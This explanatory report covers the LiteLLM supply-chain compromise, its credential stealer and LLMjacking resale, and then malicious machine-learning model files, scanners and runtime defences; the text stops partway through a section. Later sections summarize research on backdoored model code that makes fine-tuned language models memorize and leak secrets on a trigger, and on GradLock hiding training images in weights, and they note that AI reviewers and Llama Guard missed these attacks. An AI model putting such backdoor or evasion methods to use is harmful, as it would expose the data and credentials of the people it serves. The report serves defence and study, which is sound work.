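If the first version is right, faster patching and cleaner logs might have prevented the attack, but patching would have made no difference in the later version, where the attacker entered with a valid key. BerriAI is describing its own failure, and outsiders can't check most of what happened inside its accounts. The later version is somewhat more credible because it is more embarrassing to the company.

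### How the attacker got the release approved

The attacker first tried to change the release repository through the normal process, so that the pipeline would fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. This failed because the release repository tightly restricted who could approve changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to override the restrictions and make the change directly.

The review rule stopped the two stolen maintainer identities but couldn't stop the owner's, because the owner's account could disable the rule. A rule that one account can disable is only as strong as the protection on that account, and a copy of this account's token was stored in an experimental tool.

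The release also needed approval. Normally, an authorized engineer started it and the account tied to the office device approved it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. IT-Administrator explains that the team did this so that two engineers could ship bug fixes for older versions every day. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

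A two-person rule relies on two tokens representing two people. It protects against a single dishonest or careless engineer, and against a thief who has compromised only one engineer. Here, a single theft from the build system had given the thief two identities.

Jensen and Wang argue that even if the rule had not been relaxed, the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. They think the attacker used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. If so, the stricter rule would have forced the attacker to make an additional visible change.

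Probably no one would have seen it in time. The attacker had already overridden the protection on the release repository, a very visible change, and the malicious version still appeared on PyPI. It was between three and five in the morning in California, whose time zone Jensen and Wang use. The times below come from The Hacker News, except for the time when the maintainers noticed, which comes from Jensen and Wang.

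| Time on October 21 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the branch protection and points the pipeline at the malicious repository |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
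| Shortly before 13:00 | The maintainers become aware of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | The last malicious Docker tags are gone or point to clean images |

The Docker images stayed up almost an hour longer than the PyPI package because BerriAI had to wake the people who could access its Docker registry. Socket published a warning, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), at 13:41 UTC, more than half an hour before the images were removed. Restricting who can publish to a registry is sensible, but it slows removal if those people are asleep.

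### What the valid signature proved

A digital signature is a value that software computes from a file using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since.

On October 21 this check correctly confirmed that the images came from BerriAI's pipeline and that nobody had altered them on the way to the user. It did not verify whether the pipeline had started from the right source code, or whether the engineers whose accounts approved the release knew about it. Users who verified the signature therefore also got the malware. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that the company's pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

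The short-lived credentials that PyPI issues through Trusted Publishers had the same limit, because the request for a publishing token came from the genuine pipeline. The attackers controlled the instructions that the pipeline followed, so in October they could make it publish for them. In March they had needed to steal a publishing credential.

Immutable tags didn't help much either. They would stop an attacker from replacing an older version, and BerriAI says all earlier versions remained safe, but 1.107.0 was new and got a new tag. The malicious build also went out under "latest" and two similar labels, which can't have been immutable because a label for the newest version has to move at every release. Servers that fetched "latest" during the two and a half hours received the malicious image from the official source, though the official image had been the safe choice in March.

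According to Help Net Security, the Docker image's build records listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm. A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that compares the recorded source with the expected name would reject the image. Automated signature verification would benefit from checking the recorded source too.

IT-Administrator notes that the official source for version 1.107.0 on GitHub didn't contain the malware. Only comparing that source with the published package would have exposed it, and few users do this.

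### The stealer and the loader

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two components. Both used startup hooks to run every time Python started, as one of the March versions had.

The first component collected credentials for cloud providers, Kubernetes, Docker and code repositories, along with saved browser logins and login files for AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. On cloud machines, it also requested the credentials of the machine's role from the metadata service, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). It then encrypted everything and sent it to an address resembling LiteLLM's.

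The malware also targeted the gateway's database, where operators can store provider keys instead of keeping them in environment variables. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the malware tried to take these keys without LiteLLM running. A company that had moved its keys from environment variables to the database, perhaps as a precaution after March, could therefore still lose them if the malware could reach the database.

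The second component was a loader, a small program that fetches and runs other code. Ankura (2026) reports that on Linux and macOS, the loader read a server's name from a public GitHub file and checked that server for new Python code every hour. The attacker could therefore decide after the infection what to run on the machine, which might include code to change a model's answers or install a more lasting foothold.

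Researchers saw only test values in the GitHub file before GitHub removed it, so they found no evidence that the loader delivered anything harmful. Removing the file should have cut off copies of the loader that still depended on it. However, an operator can't be certain that an infected machine received nothing, because a loader's code doesn't show what it fetched earlier.

The startup hooks also complicated the clean-up, because using pip to remove LiteLLM would have started the malware again. IT-Administrator reports that BerriAI advised users to delete the malicious files without starting Python and, preferably, to rebuild the environment from scratch with version 1.106.2. BerriAI also warned that failing to find the known files doesn't prove a machine is clean.

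According to Ankura, nobody has established a link between this attack and TeamPCP. The startup hooks and lookalike address are weak evidence of a link, because detailed descriptions of the March malware had been public for months.

### About 49,000 downloads

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud-security company, put PyPI downloads at about 49,000. This figure excludes the Docker images. Wiz dates the quarantine to 13:20, three minutes earlier than the maintainers do.

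PyPI had counted more than 119,000 downloads in March, over a period about 50% longer. The rate per minute was lower in October, even though LiteLLM had become more popular. Socket puts its weekly downloads at about 23 million, or an average of about 2,300 per minute. At that rate, people and build systems would have downloaded LiteLLM about 230,000 times while the malicious version was available. Roughly a fifth of downloads were therefore of that version, compared with PyPI's estimate of 40–50% of installations for March.

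This comparison is crude because the counts come from different sources and traffic varies over the day. But the drop is large enough to suggest that more users had pinned their versions after the first attack, or had begun to wait before installing new releases.

The Vanguard USA also repeats The Record's statement that the attack is believed to have affected tens of thousands of users. That figure is probably too high if it is based on the download count.

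### Stolen model access and its resale

The attacker was particularly interested in access to AI models. Jensen and Wang write that the attacker searched BerriAI's own systems mainly for keys to the model providers. Wiz observed the attacker testing AWS credentials stolen from victims within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they gave access to.

Counted from the upload, that is around 16:10 UTC, nearly three hours after PyPI blocked the package. A team in California that heard about the attack on arriving at work may not have had time to replace any keys before the testing started.

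AWS credentials are useful for this because Amazon sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. A thief doesn't need a key from Anthropic, for example, if a stolen cloud role has permission to call Anthropic's models there. Amazon bills the role's owner for the usage. Thieves test stolen credentials first because they don't yet know which ones still work or what they allow.

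Wiz connected the tests with LLMjacking. In its simplest form, the thief uses the stolen access for their own work. A reseller can instead run a gateway, much like LiteLLM, loaded with stolen credentials. The reseller gives each customer an address and a newly created key, and the gateway forwards the customer's requests to a real model provider using one of the stolen credentials. The customer never sees that credential and may not know it is stolen.

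If the owner of a stolen key revokes it, the reseller switches to another one, and customers may notice nothing. This makes a large mixed haul attractive, because several hundred keys can support a service for as long as some of the victims do not notice the theft. The reseller also pays nothing for the models, so even a price far below the provider's leaves a profit.

The victim's loss depends on how fast the thief can send requests and how long the theft goes unnoticed. A spending limit caps the loss, but reaching it also cuts off the victim's own applications. The provider's records also attribute requests from the reseller's customers to the victim's account, which can cause the victim trouble beyond the bill.

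A bill can also rise for reasons other than theft. LiteLLM describes a bug in July 2026 that stopped the gateway from reusing stored parts of earlier requests to Claude through Bedrock. Affected teams saw their daily spending double or triple for the same work, though every answer was correct. An operator who looked only at that week's total could easily have confused the bug with theft. Records of the credential and origin of each request are much better evidence.

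Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, examined roughly 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. A stranger can send requests through such a gateway at the owner's expense without stealing or even seeing the provider keys stored on it. Replacing those keys wouldn't stop the abuse, because the gateway would use the new ones.

### What BerriAI changed afterwards

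BerriAI first locked its public registries against new uploads and removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account that it was confident the attacker hadn't touched. It then assumed that the attacker had taken every credential the company owned. Jensen and Wang say that the company traced the tokens the attacker could have reached but was also revoking all the others, at every internal system and outside supplier. That was probably the right decision despite a few days' disruption, because a single missed revocation had already caused this much damage.

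On October 23, BerriAI replaced the key it used to sign Docker images. Users had to decide whether the announcement of the new key was genuine, because it came through GitHub two days after an attacker had controlled the owner's account there. On October 30, the company reported that GitHub now showed the change as verified, and it published the new key's fingerprint so that users could compare it with the key they had received.

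LiteLLM stopped using the stored signing key on November 15, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. It switched to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity at each release and receives a short-lived certificate. A thief can no longer copy the key and sign images elsewhere. The change would not have stopped the October release, because the genuine pipeline would have received a valid certificate for the malicious image.

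*Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) announced on October 27 that BerriAI will first distribute fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities privately, then publish them once organizations have had time to upgrade. BerriAI's reasoning is that AI agents can study a published fix and work out how to attack systems that don't have it yet. The company promises that all security fixes will still become public.

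The argument has some force, because a gateway that holds many provider keys is an obvious target in the hours after a fix appears. But users outside the private group will run vulnerable software while others already have the fix. If someone inside the group leaks it, or an attacker gets into the private registry, those users will face an attack they cannot prevent. The registry also addresses flaws in LiteLLM's code, and the October attacker did not need such a flaw.

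## Model files that run code when they are loaded

The malicious LiteLLM releases reached their victims as software packages. A downloaded model can also run code on the user's machine, even if every package there is genuine, because some model formats contain instructions that the loading software executes. Like code in a package, these instructions can access any credential available to the process that runs them.

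### Why some model files contain more than numbers

A model consists of weights and an architecture, the sequence of operations that uses the weights to turn an input into an output. Someone who shares a model has to include the architecture or rely on the recipient already having it.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five widely used frameworks save models. Some formats put everything into one file, so a single loading call rebuilds the model. Others store only the weights, and the user must get the architecture separately. Some formats save Python objects directly, while others describe the model's structure in a data format such as JSON, which stores names and values as plain text.

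A model file can be complete without containing code. XGBoost, a library for a simpler kind of model, can store a model as plain data because its models all share one structure, which the library already has the code for. Many new language models don't fit a shared structure, so they need their own code.

### How loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and Python loads the file by carrying them out. One of these instructions makes Python call a named function with values stored in the file. In an ordinary model file, this instruction might create an array of the right size for the weights. An attacker can use the same instruction to call a function that runs an operating-system command. The command runs while the file is loading, before the user has given the model any input.

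An update can't stop pickle files from running code when they are loaded, because pickle has to call functions to rebuild complicated objects. Python's documentation warns people not to load pickle files they don't trust.

Pickle data can also sit inside other formats. The neural-network framework PyTorch wraps it in a ZIP archive, and scikit-learn, a library for simpler models, commonly saves models with pickle or a closely related format. The file name doesn't reliably show whether a file contains pickle data, because several formats use extensions such as ".bin".

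### Python files that come with the model

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, has an option called "trust remote code" that lets a model's own Python files run. When a user switches it on, the library downloads the files from the model's repository and imports them. The language model DeepSeek-R1, for example, comes with a configuration file written in Python. PyTorch Hub, a service for loading models from GitHub, has a similar setting.

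Unlike the instructions in a pickle file, this code is readable text, so a careful user can review it before running it. But the repository's owner, or a thief with the owner's token, can change the files after the review. Users can avoid receiving such a change by pinning the revision they reviewed.

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7% of the total. New ones peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released new model families. The two smallest hubs in the study, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, had 42 repositories between them, all of which relied on custom code.

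The researchers then found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files could run while a model was loading, and checked those files with automated tools. Bandit reported at least one weakness in 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories. However, 78% of its findings there concerned a common Python statement that is rarely dangerous. YARA, which looks for patterns typical of malware, matched files in 2,562 repositories, but 83% of those matches were for a 3D-graphics file format. These figures reflect coding habits and false alarms and don't measure the amount of malware.

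A third tool, Semgrep, reported problems in 1,691 Hugging Face repositories. Most of the problems involved unsafe loading of saved objects. A repository's own Python code can therefore load a pickle file even if the main weights are in a safer format.

Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 developer discussions of these settings. Some developers believed that "trust remote code" only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others thought that pinning a revision turned the setting on. Hugging Face warns users about custom code, but none of the five hubs fully isolates that code while a model loads.

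### Formats that hold only weights

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes safetensors, a format that holds only weights, as preventing code execution by design. A safetensors file lists the name, type and size of each array, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and nothing in the file can make the loader call a function.

PyTorch's weights-only mode still reads pickle files, but it accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values, and refuses to import other code. ONNX, a format that several frameworks can use, includes the model's architecture, built from a limited list of permitted operations. This makes code execution unlikely, but ONNX can't represent every model and is less suitable for further training.

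Weights-only formats don't include the code that defines the model's architecture, so the user has to get it separately. If a standard library provides it, the user has to trust only that library. If it comes as Python from the same repository as the weights, the user has to run that Python, and an attacker can put malicious code there instead.

The case for safetensors rests mainly on its simple design. Digregorio and colleagues' 2025 study left safetensors and GGUF, a format popular for running language models, to future research. Whatever the format, a bug in the program that reads the file could also let an attacker in. Someone may also have tampered with the weights themselves, which no loading restriction can detect.

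### Safe modes and "Safe" labels

Digregorio and colleagues examined two systems advertised as safe ways to load complete models: the "safe mode" of Keras, a framework for building neural networks, and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code of the attacker's choice.

Both systems describe models in JSON, which can't run by itself. But the Keras loader read the names of Python functions from the JSON and imported those functions, so choosing the right name could have the same effect as including code. The Keras developers responded by limiting imports to trusted modules. The researchers then found that functions inside Keras could switch safe mode off, and that Keras silently ignored safe mode for an older file format.

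The developers have fixed all six flaws, but users don't always install the fixes. Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer releases. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code".

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools and displays the most severe of their verdicts. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded one working exploit for each flaw, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one never got a final result. None of the scanners supported the format of the two "Safe" files, so a "Safe" label can mean that no suitable tool examined the file. The scanners also marked harmless Keras models as "Unsafe" for containing a type of layer that can hold custom code.

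The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the example had safe mode switched on, a setting the researchers had just bypassed. The number of people worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small and came partly from social media, but the change is large.

### Code that runs after loading

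Checking a model only while it loads misses code that runs when someone uses the model. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, has legitimate operations for file reading and network communication, and a model can include them among its calculations. In one published test attack, a model read a private login key during inference and sent it to a server.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a tool for catching such behaviour. RE-MOAT watches the requests that a process makes to the operating system, such as to open a file, connect to a server or start another program. Models in the same framework make very similar requests, so the researchers recorded the normal requests of 600 harmless models of their own and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. The tool reports anything outside that record.

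RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks in a laboratory test, including the TensorFlow attack on the login key. The researchers also describe threats during training, but they tested only loading and inference. They haven't shown that the method works during training, when a process legitimately reads datasets and writes large files.

They also ran RE-MOAT on Hugging Face files from repositories last updated in 2025. They excluded about 12% of the files because these needed additional libraries, which left 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all were malicious. Some ran operating-system commands, and others opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's machine. The scan covered only loading, so it doesn't measure how many models on the hub attack during inference.

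### What the 41 confirmed samples did

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads a model and tries to use it. It traces each request to the operating system back to the model operation that caused it, which helps separate the model's behaviour from the framework's. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

The researchers scanned 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. Thirty of these launched programs or ran other code outside normal model operations, 14 made suspicious outbound connections, four interfered with system files or settings, and one tried to raise its own privileges. Some models did more than one of these things.

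Only one of the 41 fell into the information theft category. It collected details about the machine, its user accounts and its environment variables, where training jobs often keep their keys, and sent the results to outside servers. The model had no recorded downloads when ModelShield found it, and Hugging Face's scanner had already flagged it.

The one-in-41 figure counts observed behaviour. A reverse shell may steal nothing during a test, but whoever is at the other end can look for credentials later. One sample that opened a reverse shell was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield found it.

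"Malicious" here refers to what the file did, whatever the uploader's purpose. The names of 33 of the 41 repositories contain "bypass", "poc" (for proof of concept) or "rce" (for remote code execution). Most were probably demonstrations by people studying scanners. Thirty-five of the 41 had no recorded downloads. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware, the information thief and the reverse shell with 108 downloads. Both have "test" in the name of the account or repository, so they may also have been experiments, but anyone who loaded them would still have been at risk.

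Ali and Case classify 22 of the samples as acting during loading and 19 as acting during use. This division is doubtful because the second group includes the reverse shell with 108 downloads, which their own trace shows starting while the model was loading.

The researchers continued scanning Hugging Face until August 19 and found 105 more malicious models among another 224,164. They describe two of these as real-world malware. One searched the machine administrator's command history for credentials, then opened a reverse shell. The other started a command shell while loading and already had 126 downloads when ModelShield found it within an hour of its upload. Ali and Case don't fully break down the 105, so the number that sought credentials is unknown.

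### Flagged files and confirmed malware

Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported much larger numbers. By April 2025, it had found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to the 2025 study by Digregorio and colleagues. One model can have many issues, and an issue may be only a feature that an attacker could misuse, so neither number is a count of malicious models.

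Ali and Case ran four static scanners, which examine a file without loading it, on 10,000 of their models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them. The researchers inspected these by hand and confirmed eight as malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for every real case.

| Source | What it covered | Result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 issues in 51,700 models | Unsafe or suspicious features |
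| Siddiq and colleagues, using Bandit | 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code | 2,824 repositories | Possible weaknesses in the code |
| Digregorio and colleagues, using RE-MOAT | 77,974 Hugging Face files | 23 files | Confirmed malicious behaviour |
| Ali and Case, first scan | 105,000 Hugging Face models | 41 models | Confirmed malicious behaviour |
| Ali and Case, later scan | 224,164 Hugging Face models | 105 models | Malicious behaviour |

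The last three results correspond to roughly one malicious item in 3,400, one in 2,600 and one in 2,100. This trend may not reflect a real increase, since the studies used different tools and selected models differently, and RE-MOAT counted files instead of models. In all three, malicious models were a small fraction of 1% of uploads. An earlier study cited by Ali and Case found a lower rate, with 91 malicious models among more than 705,000.

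These are proportions of uploads, so they don't measure the chance that a particular user will load a malicious model. Most people download a few popular models, while most of the confirmed samples had no downloads. But one successful imitation of a popular release could do more harm than dozens of obscure test files.

### The imitation of an OpenAI release

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer identified a malicious Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attackers chose a similar name and copied the model's description almost word for word. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the repository was among the most popular on the site, with over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours.

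HiddenLayer thought these figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated". The attackers probably created much of the download count themselves to make the repository look trustworthy, so it is an even worse guide to the number of victims than it was for LiteLLM.

The instructions were to copy the repository and run a script. Downloading the repository didn't infect a machine by itself, but running the script started a chain of steps that ended with a program for stealing credentials. Running a script to set up a new model isn't unusual, so the request may not have seemed suspicious.

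The program took saved browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, and login data for Discord and Telegram. A session cookie keeps a user logged in to a website, so a thief who copies one may be able to use the account without passing a two-factor check, much as the attacker in October used a stolen GitHub token.

HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run a file from the repository to treat the whole machine as compromised and wipe it before logging in to anything from it. A new password set on an infected machine may be stolen too. Victims also had to replace the credentials stored on the machine, including cloud tokens and login keys for other machines, and end their open browser sessions.

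The user started the script directly, so switching off "trust remote code" or choosing a weights-only format would not have stopped this attack. Checking whether the repository belonged to OpenAI's account would have exposed the imitation. The download and like counts would only have made the imitation more convincing.

### How well the defences work

Ali and Case tested several defences on an existing collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle-based files. Digregorio and colleagues used the same collection in their 2026 study after removing three files that worked only on Windows and reclassifying one that contained no attack. The table's rows for PyTorch's weights-only mode and RE-MOAT come from the 2026 study, and the others come from Ali and Case.

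| Defence | How it works | Malicious files missed | Harmless files blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Restricts loading | 0 of 80 | 96 of 254 (38%) |
| PickleBall | Restricts loading | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20%) |
| ModelScan | Scans the file | 9 of 84 (11%) | 16 of 252 (6%) |
| PickleScan | Scans the file | 5 of 84 (6%) | 16 of 252 (6%) |
| ModelAudit | Scans the file | 2 of 84 (2%) | 91 of 252 (36%) |
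| RE-MOAT | Watches the model run | 21 of 80 (26%) | 0 of 254 |
| ModelShield | Watches the model run | 37 of 84 (44%) | 0 of 252 |

Restricted loading blocked every malicious file in these tests, but it also refuses many legitimate models. PyTorch's weights-only mode isn't meant to load complete models, so many of its 96 refusals are the intended result. PickleBall, a research tool, analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks all others. It still refused a fifth of the harmless files. A user in a hurry may respond to a refusal by turning the protection off.

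The high miss rates of the two runtime tools exaggerate how often they fail to detect harmful files. Of ModelShield's 37 misses, 23 were files that ran but did nothing harmful, usually just printing a message. Four more failed before doing anything, and one was a labelling mistake. The remaining nine were attacks that couldn't run on the test machine because it used Linux instead of Windows or lacked a package. After the researchers installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected five of the nine. All of RE-MOAT's 21 misses were files that its creators considered harmless to the computer.

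Runtime tools can still miss real attacks. ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models that Ali and Case confirmed in their sample of 10,000. Of the other three, two crashed the loading software first, and one read a sensitive file but took no further harmful action. A runtime tool can detect only what a model does during the test, so it may miss code that acts only on a particular input or after a delay.

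ModelShield's score on the 41 models from the hub needs the same caution, because the set consisted only of models it had found. It therefore detected all 41, while ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56% and ModelAudit 93%. Many of the models' names suggest that someone built them specifically to defeat ModelScan or PickleScan. The low scores of these two scanners show that determined people can get past them, but probably understate how well they detect ordinary malware.

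A tool's results also depend on how researchers run it. Fickling, a program for analysing pickle files, missed 82 of the 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's test but none of the 80 in Digregorio and colleagues' test. Ali and Case used it to examine files and found that it couldn't read PyTorch's archives. Digregorio and colleagues also used a mode that checks pickle data as it loads.

Runtime checks are slower than static ones. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan and less than 0.1 for PickleScan. One copy could process about 4,900 models a day, though the researchers limited it to files of up to 5 GB. This is fast enough for a hub, or for a company that checks each model once before its staff use it. Because the check runs the suspicious model, the machine should hold no valuable credentials and needs a sandbox, which limits what the model's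 code can reach.

For a model with a standard architecture, it is usually best to load a weights-only file with an up-to-date library and "trust remote code" switched off. The user then doesn't have to rely on a scanner to detect an attack in the file. If the model needs its own Python code, someone has to review that code and pin the revision, and a runtime check is worth the extra seconds.

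## Malicious model code that changes training or the trained model

Code that runs during training can also alter the model the job produces, and the alteration remains in the saved model after the engineer deletes the training machine. A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, can contain it too, so a team that resumes from an old checkpoint may bring back a change it thought it had removed.

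An altered model can also carry stolen data. Companies that train on confidential data sometimes block the training machine's network access, or use egress control to limit which outside addresses it can contact. Either measure can stop a program from sending a key to an attacker's server. But neither stops data stored in the model from getting out when the company later publishes the file, gives it to a partner or lets customers send it questions.

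### Altering a model while it loads

*Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an early demonstration of code in a model file altering the model. The company added code to a pickle file containing GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model. When a program loaded the file, the code changed a small part of the weights in memory, and the model then generated the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. Adding such code can increase the file size by less than 0.1%.

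In two other demonstrations, the code replaced the functions that handle the model's input and output. One added malicious links to summaries of web pages. The other recorded what users entered and returned it to anyone whose input contained a secret word. Because the code sent the stolen text in ordinary model responses, there was no unusual traffic for a firewall to block.

Comparing the stored weights with the originals doesn't reveal this attack, because the stored weights are correct until the file loads. Comparing a fingerprint of the whole file with the publisher's would reveal a difference, but this check can fail if the code arrives in a different pickle file and alters a genuine model that the same program loads.

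If a user fine-tunes an affected model and saves it, the new file normally doesn't contain the attacker's code, so Trail of Bits built a variant that copied itself into each newly saved version. The company recommended safetensors instead of pickle, but safetensors doesn't protect against code in the Python files that accompany a model.

### Fine-tuning that memorizes secrets

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that places malicious code in those Python files. In the scenario, a company downloads a model with custom code, fine-tunes it on private records on its own computers, and offers the result as an online service. The attacker wrote the model's code but never sees the company's data, training scripts or finished weights, and the training machine has no outside connection. Once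 the service is running, the attacker can send it questions and read the answers, like any customer.

During fine-tuning, the model's code receives the training text as tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of text. The malicious code searched the tokens for sequences resembling keys, phone numbers or card numbers, and trained the model to return each one in response to a query the attacker could work out later. Language models often make up plausible strings, so each answer also included a check value calculated from the secret, which let the attacker tell memorized secrets from invented ones.

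Public datasets contain few usable secrets, so the researchers inserted artificial ones into three datasets. The artificial secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens, the proportion of private data that occurs naturally in AESLC, a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers counted a secret as recovered only if every character of the secret and its check value was correct.

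| Task and dataset | Training examples | Inserted secrets | Recovered | Task score without tampering | Task score with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (Magicoder) | 6,500 | About 170 | 98.38% | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| Medical questions (HealthCareMagic) | 12,000 | About 400 | 100% | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| Email subject lines (AESLC) | 14,436 | About 850 | 99.08% | 0.241 | 0.234 |

These results are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 3 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Task scores fell by 1.0% to 2.9%. A company would probably not notice the drop, because it would have no untampered run to compare with.

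The attack also worked on three larger models, from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, with recovery rates between 98.78% and 100%. The effect on normal performance ranged from a 6.0% loss to a 1.8% gain. An older method that used poisoned weights but no malicious code recovered none of the secrets in the main test.

There is a limit to how much a model can memorize this way. When the researchers raised the proportion of secrets in the medical dataset to 0.68%, the 3-billion-weight model returned 66.92% of them and an 8-billion-weight model returned 84.79%. At 0.82%, the rates fell to 17.08% and 46.77%. Adding more secrets reduced recovery much more than making each one longer, so an attacker who wanted only API keys would recover more of them by not targeting phone numbers as well.

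The evidence on compression is limited. With QLoRA, which keeps the original model compressed during fine-tuning, recovery on the medical dataset was 90.4%. But companies often compress a model after training to make it cheaper to run, and Li and colleagues don't report testing whether the secrets can still be recovered after that.

The recovery rates also apply only to artificial secrets. The researchers tested the search step on 18,302 real Enron emails that they had not used to develop it, and it found 98.86% of the sensitive items. However, they didn't measure how many of these real items an attacker could later recover. Only about 27% of the passages the search marked as credentials in those emails contained one, and such false matches might use up some of the model's limited capacity.

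### Defences against memorized secrets

Four automated code scanners, including Bandit, Semgrep and ModelScan, raised no alerts about the malicious code. The researchers also asked two AI models to review it, Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times. None of the 30 reviews identified data theft or poisoning.

The prompt asked the AI for a general security review and didn't mention backdoors. One review, which the researchers include as a typical example, still rated the unusual handling of training updates as a high risk to data integrity. An engineer who followed up that warning might have found the attack. The researchers concede that someone who manually traced the data flow through the code could also find it.

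The training logs showed little sign of tampering. The tampered run took 13.8% longer than a normal run, but its reported loss, the measure of error that engineers usually watch, was similar. The researchers suggest monitoring how much each layer of the model changes, though they didn't test this as a defence.

The researchers also tried Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that screens answers for unsafe content. It blocked 77% of the answers containing plain secrets but only 6% once the researchers had disguised the secrets. Two tools for finding hidden triggers also failed, although the researchers had designed the trigger to defeat one of them.

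Differential privacy was the only defence that stopped the attack completely, reducing recovery to zero. It limits how much any single training example can influence the model and adds random noise to the updates. However, it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning where the company needed to teach the model something new. Li and colleagues add that malicious code could switch the protection off, because both run in the same process.

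A sandbox around the training job would not help much, because the attack consists of calculations that training is allowed to perform. The researchers recommend refusing custom model code by default. This can be difficult because, by their count, nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face need such code, although it is rare on the site as a whole.

Removing credentials from the data before training is more dependable, because a model can't memorize a key that isn't in its training data. But the cleaning has to be thorough. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

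The researchers estimate that an attacker would need about 880 queries to collect 850 secrets from the deployed model. The operator could also slow the attacker down or expose the theft by limiting each customer's requests or setting an alert for long runs of similarly structured questions.

### GradLock: images stored in the weights

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents GradLock, an attack on image-recognition models delivered through a training toolkit. The user trains a model with the toolkit on private images, then releases the weights. The attacker needs a copy of those weights, so access to an online service that only answers queries would not be enough.

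This condition is realistic in some settings. Some secure research facilities let staff take out a trained model after a check, but not the data. In federated learning, several organizations train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, which the attacker might control. Many users also publish their models.

GradLock copies training images into some of the weights in the model's final layers before training starts, and prevents training from changing those weights. The other weights adjust to compensate, so the model still learns its task. Anyone who knows where the images are stored can later read them from the trained model.

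The researchers tested three established image networks (VGGNet-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) and two newer Transformer-based ones. They used the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Imagenette (everyday objects) and CelebA (celebrity faces). They hid 100 images of 64 by 64 pixels in each model and recovered them almost perfectly, with a similarity score of 1.000 out of 1. Extraction took less than a second.

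Attacks that try to reconstruct training images from an untampered model do far worse than GradLock. The researchers tested three, which reached similarity scores of about 0.5 on digits and at most 0.214 on faces. GradLock avoids the difficulty of reconstructing images because the pixels are already in the file.

At the default setting, which has room for about 146 images, the model's test accuracy fell by 0.20%, to 88.7%. At the maximum of 246 images, it fell by 0.87%. But the researchers had given the final layers plenty of room. In some models with narrower and deeper final layers, accuracy fell by more than 7%, which a user might well notice.

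Kim and colleagues also checked whether the images survive common changes to a finished model:

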